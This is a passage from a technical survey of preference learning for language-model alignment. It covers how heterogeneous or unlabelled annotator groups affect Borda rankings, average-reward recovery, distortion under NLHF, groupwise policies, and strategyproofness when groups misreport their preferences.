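If X and Y are equally common in the data, Y has the highest Borda count as long as Z makes up less than 3.7% of the responses. Above that share, X overtakes Y, although nobody's preferences have changed. This can happen even with unlimited data, and it may be common. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each answer appears could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the top answer.

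They also criticize the Borda count for favoring mediocre responses. In their example, three groups of equal size assign rewards of (0, 1, 4), (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to short, medium and long summaries. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count but the lowest average reward. This is a fault only by utilitarian standards. Medium summaries are the maximin choice, because the third group gets zero reward from the other two lengths.

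### Recovering the average reward

No algorithm can always rank responses by average reward from unlabelled comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always choose the response they value more, and Shirali and colleagues prove it for any choice probabilities that vary continuously with reward. In an earlier example, a third of people prefer X by 10 units and the rest prefer Y by 2 units, so Y wins 59% of the time. Y would also win 59% of the time if everybody preferred it by 0.35 units. The win rate is the same in both populations, but average reward favors X in the first and Y in the second. The data do determine the share of people who prefer one response to another, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls the conditional preference distribution. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*,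 study how badly training on such win rates can serve the average user.

An extra assumption can make the average reward recoverable. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume that people's deviations from the average reward are symmetric, so that each deviation is as common as its opposite. Of any two responses, the one with the higher average reward then wins most comparisons between them. Their method therefore looks for the reward function that predicts the most choices correctly, rather than the one that makes the choices most probable. For linear rewards, the error in the direction of the average weights shrinks as n^(−1/3) with n comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many. They report that earlier methods of similar generality achieve only n^(−1/d) with d features, so with ten features, halving the error would take 1,024 times as many comparisons.

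In simulations with AI personas modelled on real people, the method contradicted the population's average preference on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard method. In the example with X and Y, which violates the symmetry assumption, the method would choose Y, as the Borda count does. An average is also not enough for maximin welfare, because the split and indifferent populations have the same average.

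Siththaranjan and colleagues instead try to detect the disagreement with distributional preference learning, which fits a distribution of rewards to each response. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness comparisons and 77% for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 53% when the two were mixed. Scoring responses by the low end of their distributions, a kind of pessimism about hidden context, also reduced the share of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers for which the model preferred the harmful answer, from 25% with a standard reward model to 13%.

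However, the method can't solve the identification problem. When every pair is tied, as in the opening example with A, B and the compromise C, equal means fit the data perfectly with any variances.

### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that the failure described at the start of this section extends to every possible pair of responses. If half the population has weights θ and the other half −θ, every comparison splits evenly. They address this by asking each person to choose a favorite among three responses.

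Suppose that group 1 assigns rewards of 1, 0 and −1 to A, C and B, and group 2 assigns the reverse. In the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its reward. Members of both groups therefore pick C with probability 1/(e + 1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.24, whereas an indifferent population picks it a third of the time. Pairwise questions cannot reveal that few people have the compromise, C, as their favorite.

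Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometric work by Fox and colleagues (2012). With infinitely many people, one three-way choice from each determines the entire distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the features vary freely in a region around zero and that very large weights be rare enough. The responses people see must also be unrelated to their preferences. This condition would fail if religious users asked more questions about faith.

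This result concerns identification and gives no convergence rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 940 people are enough to distinguish C's share of 24% from a third, compared with 88 people who each answer the question about A and B twice. If all the rewards are half as large, C's share is 31% and the 940 rises to about 10,800.

Pairwise comparisons can also identify a person's weights if that person compares enough pairs for the feature differences to span all d dimensions. With 4,096 features, this means at least 4,096 different pairs per person. Even that many would not suffice in practice, because the argument uses exact choice probabilities, and a single answer to each pair only roughly indicates them.

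Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person answered once. For the two opposite personalities, three-way choices raised the accuracy of the best learned model from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each. Models trained with the true labels and more data reached 76.0% and 77.3%. Some of the improvement may arise because a choice among three responses carries more information than a choice between two.

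### Training a policy without reward models

Shirali and colleagues ask how much annotator information DPO needs to maximize the average reward. With two answers from each person, they can estimate how much people vary and correct the predicted choice probabilities. If Δ is a random person's reward difference and Δ̄ its average, then

average of σ(Δ) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) × variance of Δ.

Ordinary DPO omits the last term. When a third of people prefer X by 2 units and the rest prefer Y by 0.5, X wins 54.5% of the time. The formula gives 58.3% without the last term and 55.5% with it. But when the preferences are 10 and 2 units, as in the earlier example, the full formula gives −0.40, which is not a valid probability. The approximation is therefore worst for strong minority preferences, which are also the ones that ordinary DPO distorts most.

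At the other extreme, suppose that one member of every group judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues then obtain a consistent method, meaning one that converges to the best policy as the data grow. It keeps only the pairs on which all groups agree. Because σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x,

P(all prefer a) / P(all prefer b) = e^(Δ_1 + … + Δ_M),

so the unanimous answers reveal the sum of the groups' reward differences, and hence the average.

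The method wastes a lot of data. If 24 groups are all close to indifferent, they all agree on about one pair in 8.4 million. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, every consistent method of this type must discard all pairs with any disagreement. The theorem covers losses that depend on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Fitting a separate reward model to each group and averaging the results avoids the waste but requires training more models.

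In an experiment with Llama-3-8B and three simulated groups, training on unanimous answers raised the policy's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the experiment redrew the groups' answers to each pair until they agreed, so the result does not account for the pairs that would be lost when groups disagree.

### Inferring the groups

The remaining approach is to reconstruct the missing labels. Chakraborty and colleagues motivate it with an impossibility result for a single reward model. If group u makes up a share η_u of the data, the distance between its true weights and the single model's weights is at least ε(1 − η_u)/(4L). L is an upper bound on the length of the feature vectors, and ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. A second theorem turns this into a lower bound on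 how much the group loses compared with a policy trained for it alone.

That comparison makes the theorem weaker than its name suggests. When groups conflict, every shared policy leaves some group with such a loss, even if the rewards are known, so the theorem does not show that several reward models lead to a better shared policy than one does. The paper's experiment is better evidence of harm to minorities. As the ratio between two simulated groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%.

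Their algorithm, MaxMin-RLHF, uses a form of expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps.

1. Assign each person to the group whose current reward model makes all of that person's answers most probable.
2. Refit each group's reward model to the answers of the people assigned to it.

The algorithm needs the number of groups, a record of which answers came from the same person, and several answers per person. The table shows how often the assignment step would put a person in the wrong group when there are two equal groups with opposite preferences, even if the groups' rewards were known.

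| Reward difference in each group | 1 answer per person | 5 answers | 25 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 28% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.4% | about 0% |

All-or-nothing assignment can also produce groups that don't exist. Suppose everybody is indifferent between A and B and answers the same question three times. Sorting people by their more frequent answer creates one group that chose A 75% of the time and another that chose it 25% of the time. The fitted reward differences are 1.1 and −1.1, and adding more people does not bring them closer to the true value of zero.

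Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on 60 simulated people from two groups, and it had assigned everyone to the correct group after four rounds. They don't bound the number of comparisons it needs, and grouping people correctly is even harder when a minority is small.

Chidambaram and colleagues instead use fractional memberships, weighting each person's answers by the probability that the person belongs to each group. This accounts for uncertainty about who belongs to which group, but the procedure can still stop at a poor solution. They then train one policy to minimize the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much less reward it gets from this policy than from the policy that would be best for it alone. Adding a constant to a group's rewards does not change its regret, so comparing regret across groups does not require a common zero for rewards, although it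 does require a common scale. On simulated survey respondents from four countries, with 32 questions each, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

### A clustering bound with a permanent error

Park and colleagues prove an error bound for inferred groups. Their algorithm first learns a shared representation from everyone's comparisons. It then searches for the K sets of weights, and the assignment of people to them, that make the data most probable. Each inferred group gets its own policy.

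Leaving out constants, factors for the reward range and terms that shrink with the total amount of data, the average suboptimality per person is at most

[(kK log(N_p/k) + log(K/δ)) / N_p + disc²]^(1/4).

As before, k is the number of learned features and N_p the number of comparisons per person. The label discrepancy, disc, measures how much people differ from the rest of their cluster. For each person, it is the largest gap, over all permitted reward functions, between the average log-likelihood of that person's answers and that of the cluster's answers.

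The first term shrinks only if each person answers more questions, since recruiting more people leaves N_p unchanged. Because of the fourth root, halving this term takes about 16 times as many comparisons per person. The discrepancy term doesn't shrink with more data. Using more clusters reduces it but increases the first term.

The permanent error can be large even when people agree on which option is better. Suppose a cluster contains two people who both prefer A to B, one by 2 units and the other by 1. They choose A with probabilities 0.88 and 0.73, each about 0.075 from the cluster's average. If reward differences can be at most 2, the discrepancy is 0.15, which contributes √0.15 ≈ 0.39 to the bound.

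The bound also requires data that cover every policy, because the algorithm does not use pessimism. Park and colleagues explain that pessimism would need a confidence set for every possible clustering. Sixty people can be assigned to two groups in 2⁶⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁸.

### Uncertain membership and welfare

None of these methods bounds the welfare of one shared policy in a way that accounts for uncertainty about group membership. Chakraborty and colleagues give no sample-complexity bound, and Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the inferred groups are correct when they combine the policies. Park and colleagues' clustering bound applies to a separate policy for each cluster. Their bound for a shared policy treats every person as a group, so it needs many comparisons from each person.

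Using inferred labels in the pessimistic algorithm of Zhong and colleagues could invalidate its welfare guarantee. Suppose that 10% of the answers attributed to group 1 come from group 2, and that the true reward difference between options A and B is 2 for group 1 and −2 for group 2. The attributed answers then favor A 80% of the time, which implies a difference of 1.42. With 10,000 answers the standard error is about 0.03, so an ordinary confidence set would almost certainly exclude the true value of 2, which the guarantee requires it to contain.

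One repair is to widen the confidence sets to allow for misattributed answers. If at most a share ρ of a group's answers are misattributed, its choice probabilities shift by at most ρ, and the estimated reward difference shifts by at most ρ/γ, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the permitted range. For ρ = 0.1 and a largest permitted reward difference of 2, this allowance is 0.95. The resulting guarantee would be valid, but the allowance, like the discrepancy term, would shrink only if the assignments became more accurate.

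## Policies chosen from win rates instead of rewards

A group that mixes different people, as inferred groups often do, may make choices that no reward function can reproduce. Suppose a group consists of three equal factions. The first ranks three replies in the order X, Y, Z, the second in the order Y, Z, X, and the third in the order Z, X, Y. If everyone always picks the reply they rank higher, X beats Y in two thirds of comparisons, Y beats Z in two thirds, and Z beats X in two thirds. A reward function would have to score X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, which is impossible. The best fit under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model gives all three the same reward and predicts that either reply is equally likely to win any comparison.

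An individual's preferences can also be cyclic. Zhong and colleagues cite psychological experiments that Amos Tversky published in 1969, in which people made intransitive choices. They therefore add a second method, which chooses a policy directly from win rates.

### The von Neumann winner

The margin of option a over option b is N(a, b) = 2P(a preferred to b) − 1. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for an even split. A von Neumann winner, which social choice theorists call a maximal lottery, is a lottery whose average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. One always exists, because it is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each pick an option and the payoff is the margin. The game treats both players alike, so the most either can guarantee is an average payoff of zero.

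If one option beats all the others, the von Neumann winner always picks it. In a cycle it has to randomize. Let X beat Y by a margin of x, Y beat Z by y, and Z beat X by z. A lottery with probabilities p_X, p_Y and p_Z has an average margin of z·p_Z − x·p_Y against X. Setting this to zero, and doing the same for Y and Z, gives

p_X : p_Y : p_Z = y : z : x.

For the three factions, all margins are 1/3, so each reply gets a probability of 1/3. If X instead beats Y 80% of the time, while Y beats Z and Z beats X 60% of the time each, the margins are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the lottery gives X 20%, Y 20% and Z 60%. A bigger win for X over Y therefore raises the probability of Z, which beats X.

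### A pessimistic version for several groups

Zhong and colleagues assume finite numbers of prompts (S) and options (A), with labelled comparisons from M groups. For each prompt, their algorithm works as follows.

1. For each group and each pair of options, compute the observed margin, which is wins minus losses divided by the number of comparisons. If the group never compared the pair, the margin is 0.
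2. Average the M margins for each pair with equal weight, however many comparisons each group supplied.
3. Subtract √(2 log(4MSA²/δ) / n_min) from each averaged margin, where n_min is the number of times the least-observed group compared that pair.
4. Solve the game with these reduced payoffs and use the resulting lottery.

The third step plays the same role as pessimism about rewards. Without it, an option that won its only two comparisons would have a margin of 1. But the term is very conservative, because the group with the fewest comparisons determines it. Suppose 23 groups each compare a pair 10,000 times and one group compares it 100 times. With one prompt, three options and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.44, although the standard error of the averaged margin is about 0.005.

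With probability at least 1 − δ, no lottery beats the learned one by a margin of more than

ε = 8A log(4MSA²/δ) √(C*/n).

The coverage coefficient C* is large when the data contain few comparisons between the options in the best lottery and their possible opponents. Coverage is a stricter requirement here than it was with rewards, because no features connect one pair to another. When prompts are equally common, C* also grows at least in proportion to their number, since each prompt needs its own comparisons. The number of groups appears only in the logarithm.

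The constants make the bound loose. With one prompt, two groups and three options whose pairs appear equally often, C* is 3 if one option beats the others. The bound then falls below 1, the largest possible margin, only when each group supplies more than about 91,000 comparisons.

### The two-group simulation

Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithm on this kind of problem. Group 1 assigns rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 to the three options, and group 2 assigns 0.2, 1 and 0. The algorithm receives only the groups' choices, and group 2 supplies twice as many comparisons. If the groups have equal weight, the first option beats the second 51% of the time, a margin of 0.021. If every comparison counts equally, group 2 has double weight, and the second option beats the first 56% of the time.

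A learned lottery's shortfall is the margin by which the best opposing lottery beats it. The algorithm's shortfall decreased as the data grew from 400 to 4,000 comparisons from group 1, with 500 repetitions at each size. Pooling settles on the second option, which leaves a shortfall of 0.021 that more data does not remove.

This good result seems to come from the equal weights, while the uncertainty term seems to do harm. The term is 0.33 at the smallest sample size and 0.10 at the largest, much larger than the 0.021 gap between the two leading options. It is zero when both players pick the same option, so a lottery scores better in the pessimistic game when it overlaps with its opponent, which favors spreading probability across options. Even with exactly correct win rates, the algorithm would give the first option a probability of only 53% at 400 comparisons and 60% at 4,000, leaving shortfalls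 of 0.0098 and 0.0084. It would need about 99,000 comparisons from group 1 to choose the first option outright. Without the uncertainty term, the equally weighted margins would give average shortfalls of about 0.007 and 0.002, respectively, including the effect of sampling noise.

Zhong and colleagues also found the term conservative. The true margins were within it in every repetition, and within half of it in at least 99.4% of repetitions. Pessimism should be more useful when some pairs are much rarer than others, but this simulation did not include such cases.

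### Options that every group would replace

Without rewards, Pareto efficiency needs a new definition. Zhong and colleagues call an option dominated if every group likes some other option at least as much, and they prove that the learned lottery rarely picks a dominated option. Suppose a dominates b, and move all of b's probability, p_b, to a. The new lottery beats the old one by at least p_b² × N(a, b), where N is the margin averaged over groups. No lottery can beat the learned one by more than ε, so

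p_b ≤ √(ε / N(a, b)).

The square root makes this a weak limit. With ε = 0.01 and an average margin of 0.25, a dominated option could still get 20% of the probability. The theorem also requires that at least one group strictly prefer a, a condition used in the proof but missing from the definition. Under the definition as written, two identical options dominate each other, and if they are the only two, one of them must get at least half the probability.

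The step from p_b to the margin relies on a strong form of transitivity, meaning that if a group prefers a to b, then a must do at least as well as b against every third option. This holds under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model but fails in a cycle. If every group always prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the von Neumann winner is the even lottery over the three. Each option is still dominated, because every group prefers the same other option to it, so no algorithm can avoid picking a dominated option.

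Transitivity is a strong assumption for groups as large as countries. A country made up of the three factions violates it, even though every citizen has a consistent ranking.

### Win rates and utilitarian welfare

Zhong and colleagues show that when rewards do exist, the von Neumann winner maximizes utilitarian welfare for one group or for two equally weighted groups. With one group, the option with the highest reward beats all the others. If two groups have reward differences x and y between options a and b, then a wins more than half the time exactly when x + y > 0, because of the same logistic symmetry as in the pooled examples.

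The agreement ends with three groups. If the reward differences are 1, 1 and −3, option a has the lower total reward by 1 unit, but its average win rate is

(0.731 + 0.731 + 0.047) / 3 = 50.3%.

As with pooled comparisons, the logistic function flattens out, so the third group's stronger preference counts for too little.

### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility a method can lose by relying on win rates. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the learned policy's average utility, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. In their model, each user has their own utility between 0 and 1 for each option and prefers a to b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where β again measures how consistently people choose.

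Their main tool is a pair of straight lines that bound the logistic curve. For any user,

P(a preferred to b) − 1/2 ≤ β × [u(a)/4 − ℓ·u(b)], where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The 1/4 is the slope of the logistic function at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. Because the right-hand side is linear in utilities, the inequality also holds for averages over the population. Now let a be drawn from the von Neumann winner and b be the option with the highest average utility. The winner does not lose to b, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average, and the ratio of the two average utilities is at most

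D = 1/(4ℓ) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the same idea to language models. "Nash" refers to the Nash equilibrium of the game, not to Nash welfare. Both players must stay within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy, and the distortion is still at most D relative to the best policy within that limit.

Without a KL limit, fitting one reward function to everyone's comparisons and maximizing it selects the option with the highest Borda count. The proof for this method applies the inequality twice and gives a bound of D².

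| β | Better option's win rate at a utility difference of 1 | Bound for the von Neumann winner, D | Bound for a single reward function, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case for a single reward function lies between roughly β and β²/4 when β is large. Both bounds grow as people choose more consistently, because consistent choices reveal little about how much people care.

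If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many options. Suppose β = 5, and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from X and 0 from everything else, while 80% get 0 from X and 0.1 from each of the other options. Every comparison splits almost evenly, and a slight adjustment to these numbers makes the split exact. X has an average utility of 0.20 and each other option has 0.08, a ratio of about 2.5, but no method can tell from the data which option is X. If each user makes several comparisons, Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound only for methods that give little probability to an option that loses to all the others. A method that used the pattern in each user's answers might do better.

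Distortion also depends on where the zero of the utility scale is set. Adding 1 to every utility in this example changes no comparison but reduces the ratio from 2.5 to 1.1. The bounds are therefore meaningful only if the utility scale has a meaningful zero.

With finite data there is an additional error. If T users make k comparisons each and the rarest option makes up a share μ of the options shown, the main error term for NLHF is at most a constant times

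(1/β) √(log(AT) / (T × min(1, kμ²))).

For ten equally common options, μ is 0.1, so additional comparisons from the same user improve the bound only up to about 100 comparisons per user. The result applies to a single prompt. It is useless for free-form text, because a response that appears once in a million draws would require more than a trillion users.

### When a KL limit exposes bad rewards

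Under a KL limit, the distortion of a single reward function can grow exponentially with β. This happens because the fitted rewards are accurate for the pairs in the data, but the limit may force a choice between options that people rarely compared with each other.

Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three options. With β = 10, it can look like this:

| Option | Utility to 99.98% of users | Utility to 0.02% of users | Average utility |
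|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |

Almost all comparisons in the data are against Z. X and Y both lose nearly every time, but Y wins slightly more often (2.5 times in 10,000, compared with 2.2 for X) because its few supporters choose it so reliably, and its fitted reward is therefore higher. This matters when the reference policy almost never produces Z, which has the highest reward, because the KL limit then leaves a choice between X and Y. The reward-based policy picks Y and gets about 1/500 of the utility that X would give. NLHF instead uses the direct comparison of X with Y, which X wins 73% of the time.

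The example depends on a mismatch between the data and the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without one. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies a reward-based method that caps the fitted rewards before training the policy. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove that the method's distortion is at most a constant times β when both options in each comparison come from the reference policy. This is the same growth rate as for NLHF, so the case against reward models is weaker than the exponential bound suggests.

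### Learning for overlapping groups

A policy can have low distortion for the population and still give one group a very bad result. In the earlier example, where six people want one option and four want the other, the von Neumann winner always selects the majority's option, which gives a distortion of exactly 1 but leaves the minority with nothing.

Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by letting the policy depend on each user's groups, which a chatbot with user accounts might know. This is a different problem from finding one response for everyone. If each user belonged to only one group, a developer could run NLHF separately for each group. But a woman over 45 belongs to at least two groups and can receive only one lottery. Treating every combination as a separate group would split the data too finely, since ten groups have up to 1,024 combinations.

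The Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) algorithm keeps a lottery and a weight for every group. It processes users one at a time, and each user makes a single comparison.

1. Mix the lotteries of the user's groups, giving groups with higher weights a larger share.
2. Show the user two options and record the choice. In the active version, the first option comes from the mixture and the second is a random alternative. In the passive version, the pair is random.
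3. For each of the user's groups, move its lottery towards the winning option and away from the losing one. Raise the group's weight if its lottery seems to do better than the mixture, and lower it otherwise.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. It needs no labels beyond group membership, and no estimate of anybody's rewards.

Let T be the number of users and p_m the share who belong to group m. With probability at least 1 − δ, every group satisfies the following guarantee at the same time: no fixed lottery within the KL limit beats the policy, on average over the group's members, by a margin of more than

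ε_m = 8√(RH/(T p_m)) + 8RH/(T p_m).

For A options, R is A − 1 in the active version and A(A − 1)/2 in the passive version, so with 100 options the passive version may need 50 times as many users. H is the KL limit plus terms that grow with log(M/δ) and, extremely slowly, with T.

The expected number of users from group m is T p_m, so achieving the same guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the whole population takes a total sample 100 times as large. The algorithm combines overlapping groups without conflict, but the bound for a small group does not improve with data from users outside it. Increasing the number of groups from 6 to 600 only roughly doubles the number of users required.

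By the inequality that Gölz and colleagues use, this margin implies that the policy gives group m an average utility of at least W_m/D − 2ε_m/β, where W_m is the average utility of the best fixed lottery for that group. Brodkey and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on the factor D in the worst case, where group membership reveals nothing about preferences.

A stronger bound holds when membership is informative. Let G be the average utility that members would get if each received their own favourite, minus W_m. The group's loss is at most (D − 1) × G, plus an error that vanishes as the sample grows. For β = 5, W_m = 0.8 and G = 0.02, this bound guarantees an average utility of at least 0.77 with unlimited data, whereas the general bound guarantees 0.32. If all members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, G is zero and the distortion approaches 1.

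### Coffee and the color of the sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and measured distortion on people left out of training. The six groups were everyone, people over 45, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?".

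The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group, when people always choose the option they rated higher.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probability for every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, both methods that learned one lottery for everyone were worse for the worst-served group than not learning. They moved towards coffees that most people like but some groups like less. With noisier choices (β = 4), GLHF still had a lower worst-group distortion than NLHF (1.09 vs. 1.27 for coffee and 1.06 vs. 1.32 for the answers).

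Unsurprisingly, a policy with more information about users serves them better. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because their tastes differed from the population's, and they did not compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership. The results are also much better than the theory can explain. D is infinite when choices always follow the ratings. With about 3,000 users in training, ε_m is about 0.85 for the whole population and 2.6 for people over 45, although a margin cannot exceed 1. Reducing ε_m to 0.1 for people over 45 would require about 190,000 users in that age group.

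### Every group and the whole population

A guarantee that holds for every group may not hold at the same level for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, who all get a utility of 1 from X and 0 from Y. Group 1 contains types 1 and 2, and group 2 contains types 2 and 3. A policy that gives X only to type 2 has an average utility of 1/2 in each group, so its distortion is 2 in both. Its average utility across the population is 1/3, so its distortion there is 3. The population's distortion is higher because both groups include type 2. The problem disappears if the groups cover everyone without overlapping, or if the developer adds the whole population as another group.

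The group guarantee also differs from maximin welfare. It compares each group's welfare with the best that group could have had, so at a distortion of 2, a group whose best option is worth 0.2 may get 0.1 while another group gets 0.9. Under maximin welfare, a policy that raises the 0.1 is better, even if it lowers the 0.9 somewhat.

A policy that gives everyone the same lottery cannot offer such a guarantee in general. Suppose M groups each get a reward of 1 from a different favourite and 0 from everything else. The probabilities of the favourites sum to at most 1, so some group has an expected reward of at most 1/M and a distortion of at least M, even if the policy's designer knows every reward exactly.

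## Groups that misreport their preferences

The bounds for labelled groups assume that people answer according to their true rewards. A group can often get a policy it prefers by misreporting its preferences. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, and the only feature is 1 for the formal reply and 0 for the casual one. Group 1's weight on this feature is 1 and group 2's is −2. The average weight is −0.5, so the policy that maximizes utilitarian welfare selects the casual reply, and both groups get a reward of 0. If group 1 answers as though its weight were 3, the average becomes 0.5 and the algorithm selects the formal reply. Group 1 gains 1, group 2 loses 2, and average welfare falls by 0.5.

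Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, honest members of group 1 choose the formal reply 73% of the time, and to exaggerate they only have to choose it 95% of the time. This lie is hard to detect because a group with stronger preferences would produce the same data. If group 2 also exaggerates and the algorithm limits weights to 3, the groups report weights of 3 and −3, and the comparisons show only which reply each group prefers.

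### Manipulating the pessimistic algorithm

An algorithm is strategyproof if no group can raise its expected value by answering according to false weights, whatever the other groups answer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the pessimistic welfare algorithm of Zhong and colleagues is not strategyproof. In their example, group 1 has weights (1, 0) and group 2 has weights (0, 1). Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0).

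| | Average value of a | Average value of b | Choice | True value to group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 reports (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/8 | a | 1/2 |
| Group 1 reports (1, −1) | 1/4 | 3/8 | b | 3/4 |

Group 1 gains by pretending to dislike a feature it does not care about. The proof assumes unlimited data, so the confidence sets shrink to the reported weights and pessimism makes no difference. Pessimism protects against sampling error, not false reports. If group 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2) instead, group 1 also gains from the same lie under MaxMin-RLHF.

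A second example is meant to show that one dishonest group can cause an almost unlimited loss of welfare. All groups but one modestly like response a. The remaining group gets nothing from a and a tiny benefit ε from response b, which also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. If this group reports the largest permitted weight, B, on that feature, the algorithm chooses b and almost all the attainable welfare is lost.

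Kleine Buening and colleagues give the loss as nearly BL, where L is the largest length of a feature vector. But they get this figure by summing the groups' values, and they define welfare as an average. The average loss is about BL/M. With ten groups and B = L = 1, average welfare falls from 0.1 to nearly 0.

A false report from one group changes the average weights by at most 2B/M, and the average features of two policies differ by at most 2L, so with accurate estimates the absolute loss is at most 4BL/M. A single dishonest annotator among 10,000 is therefore nearly harmless by this measure, but a tenth of the annotators acting together could cause a loss of up to 0.4BL.

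### The price of exact truthfulness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof algorithm does badly on some problem. Suppose each of M groups gives a reward of 1 to a different favourite response, slightly less than 1 to a second choice that they all share, and almost nothing to the other responses. The shared second choice then has an average reward close to 1, while each favourite averages about 1/M.

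The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting implies that a deterministic strategyproof rule with at least three possible outcomes must always follow the preferences of one fixed group. On this problem, such a rule picks that group's favourite, so ten groups get an average of 0.1 instead of 1. A rule with only two possible outcomes can also be strategyproof, but it fails when every group dislikes both. The worst-case suboptimality for M groups is therefore at least (M − 1)/M, however much data the algorithm has.

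The extension to lotteries is less secure. It relies on a theorem by Allan Gibbard about rules that are truthful for every set of rewards consistent with a person's ranking, but the construction guarantees truthfulness for only one such set. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, note that nobody has yet characterized all the strategyproof rules for people who judge lotteries by their expected reward.

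They also show that truthfulness is easier to achieve when every decision is between two responses. With linear rewards, a separate vote on each pair is strategyproof. So is a random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and follows that person's preference. In the formality example, random dictatorship selects each reply half the time, for an average value of −0.25. That is worse than the 0 from utilitarian aggregation with honest reports but better than the −0.50 when group 1 lies.

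In the worst case, a random dictatorship loses almost all the attainable welfare, because a few people may have strong preferences while most have weak preferences in the opposite direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss on four datasets of real choices, including choices by 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment. However, their theorems assume that the algorithm receives each person's weights directly, with no estimation error.

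### A median instead of an average

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the problem and settling for approximate truthfulness. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has three steps.

1. Estimate each group's weights separately and form a confidence set around them.
2. Pick one list of weights from each group's set and take the median of each weight across the groups. Repeating this for every possible pick gives a set of medians.
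3. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over the set of medians.

A median limits the effect of exaggeration because it does not change when an extreme value becomes more extreme. If three groups' weights on formality are 1, 2 and −5, the median is 1, and it stays at 1 if the third group reports −50. The third group could move the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which would push the median further from the group's true weight.

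This argument holds only if the number of groups is odd or a rule picks one of the two middle values. The usual median of two numbers is their average, so group 1's lie in the opening example would work just as well as before.

It also needs the average features that policies can achieve to fill a box, so that a policy can set each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each median weight, and a group does best by reporting its signs truthfully. Without the box, a group can sometimes gain by misreporting. For example, if three groups with weights (1, 0.4), (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 1) choose between responses a and b from the earlier example, the median is (0.5, 0.4), which favors a. The first group prefers b, by 0.75 to 0.70, and gets it by reporting (1, 0). A language model's responses are unlikely to fill a box, because features such as length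 and detail tend to rise together.

Even with the box, truthfulness is only approximate, because the algorithm sees noisy choices instead of weights. A group with a small positive weight may appear to have a negative one, and exaggeration insures against this. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the gain from lying by a constant times

κ_m √((d + log(M/δ)) / n),

where κ_m is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in group m's data. A lie could lead to any policy, so covering the best policy is not enough. This gives up the main advantage of pessimism.

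One step in the proof wrongly treats the chosen policy as the best one for the group's own worst-case weights, but the algorithm optimizes for the worst-case median. With a single feature, the conclusion still holds because a sampling error can deprive the group of its preferred outcome only when the group's weight is smaller than the width of its confidence interval. The rate for many features needs a different proof.

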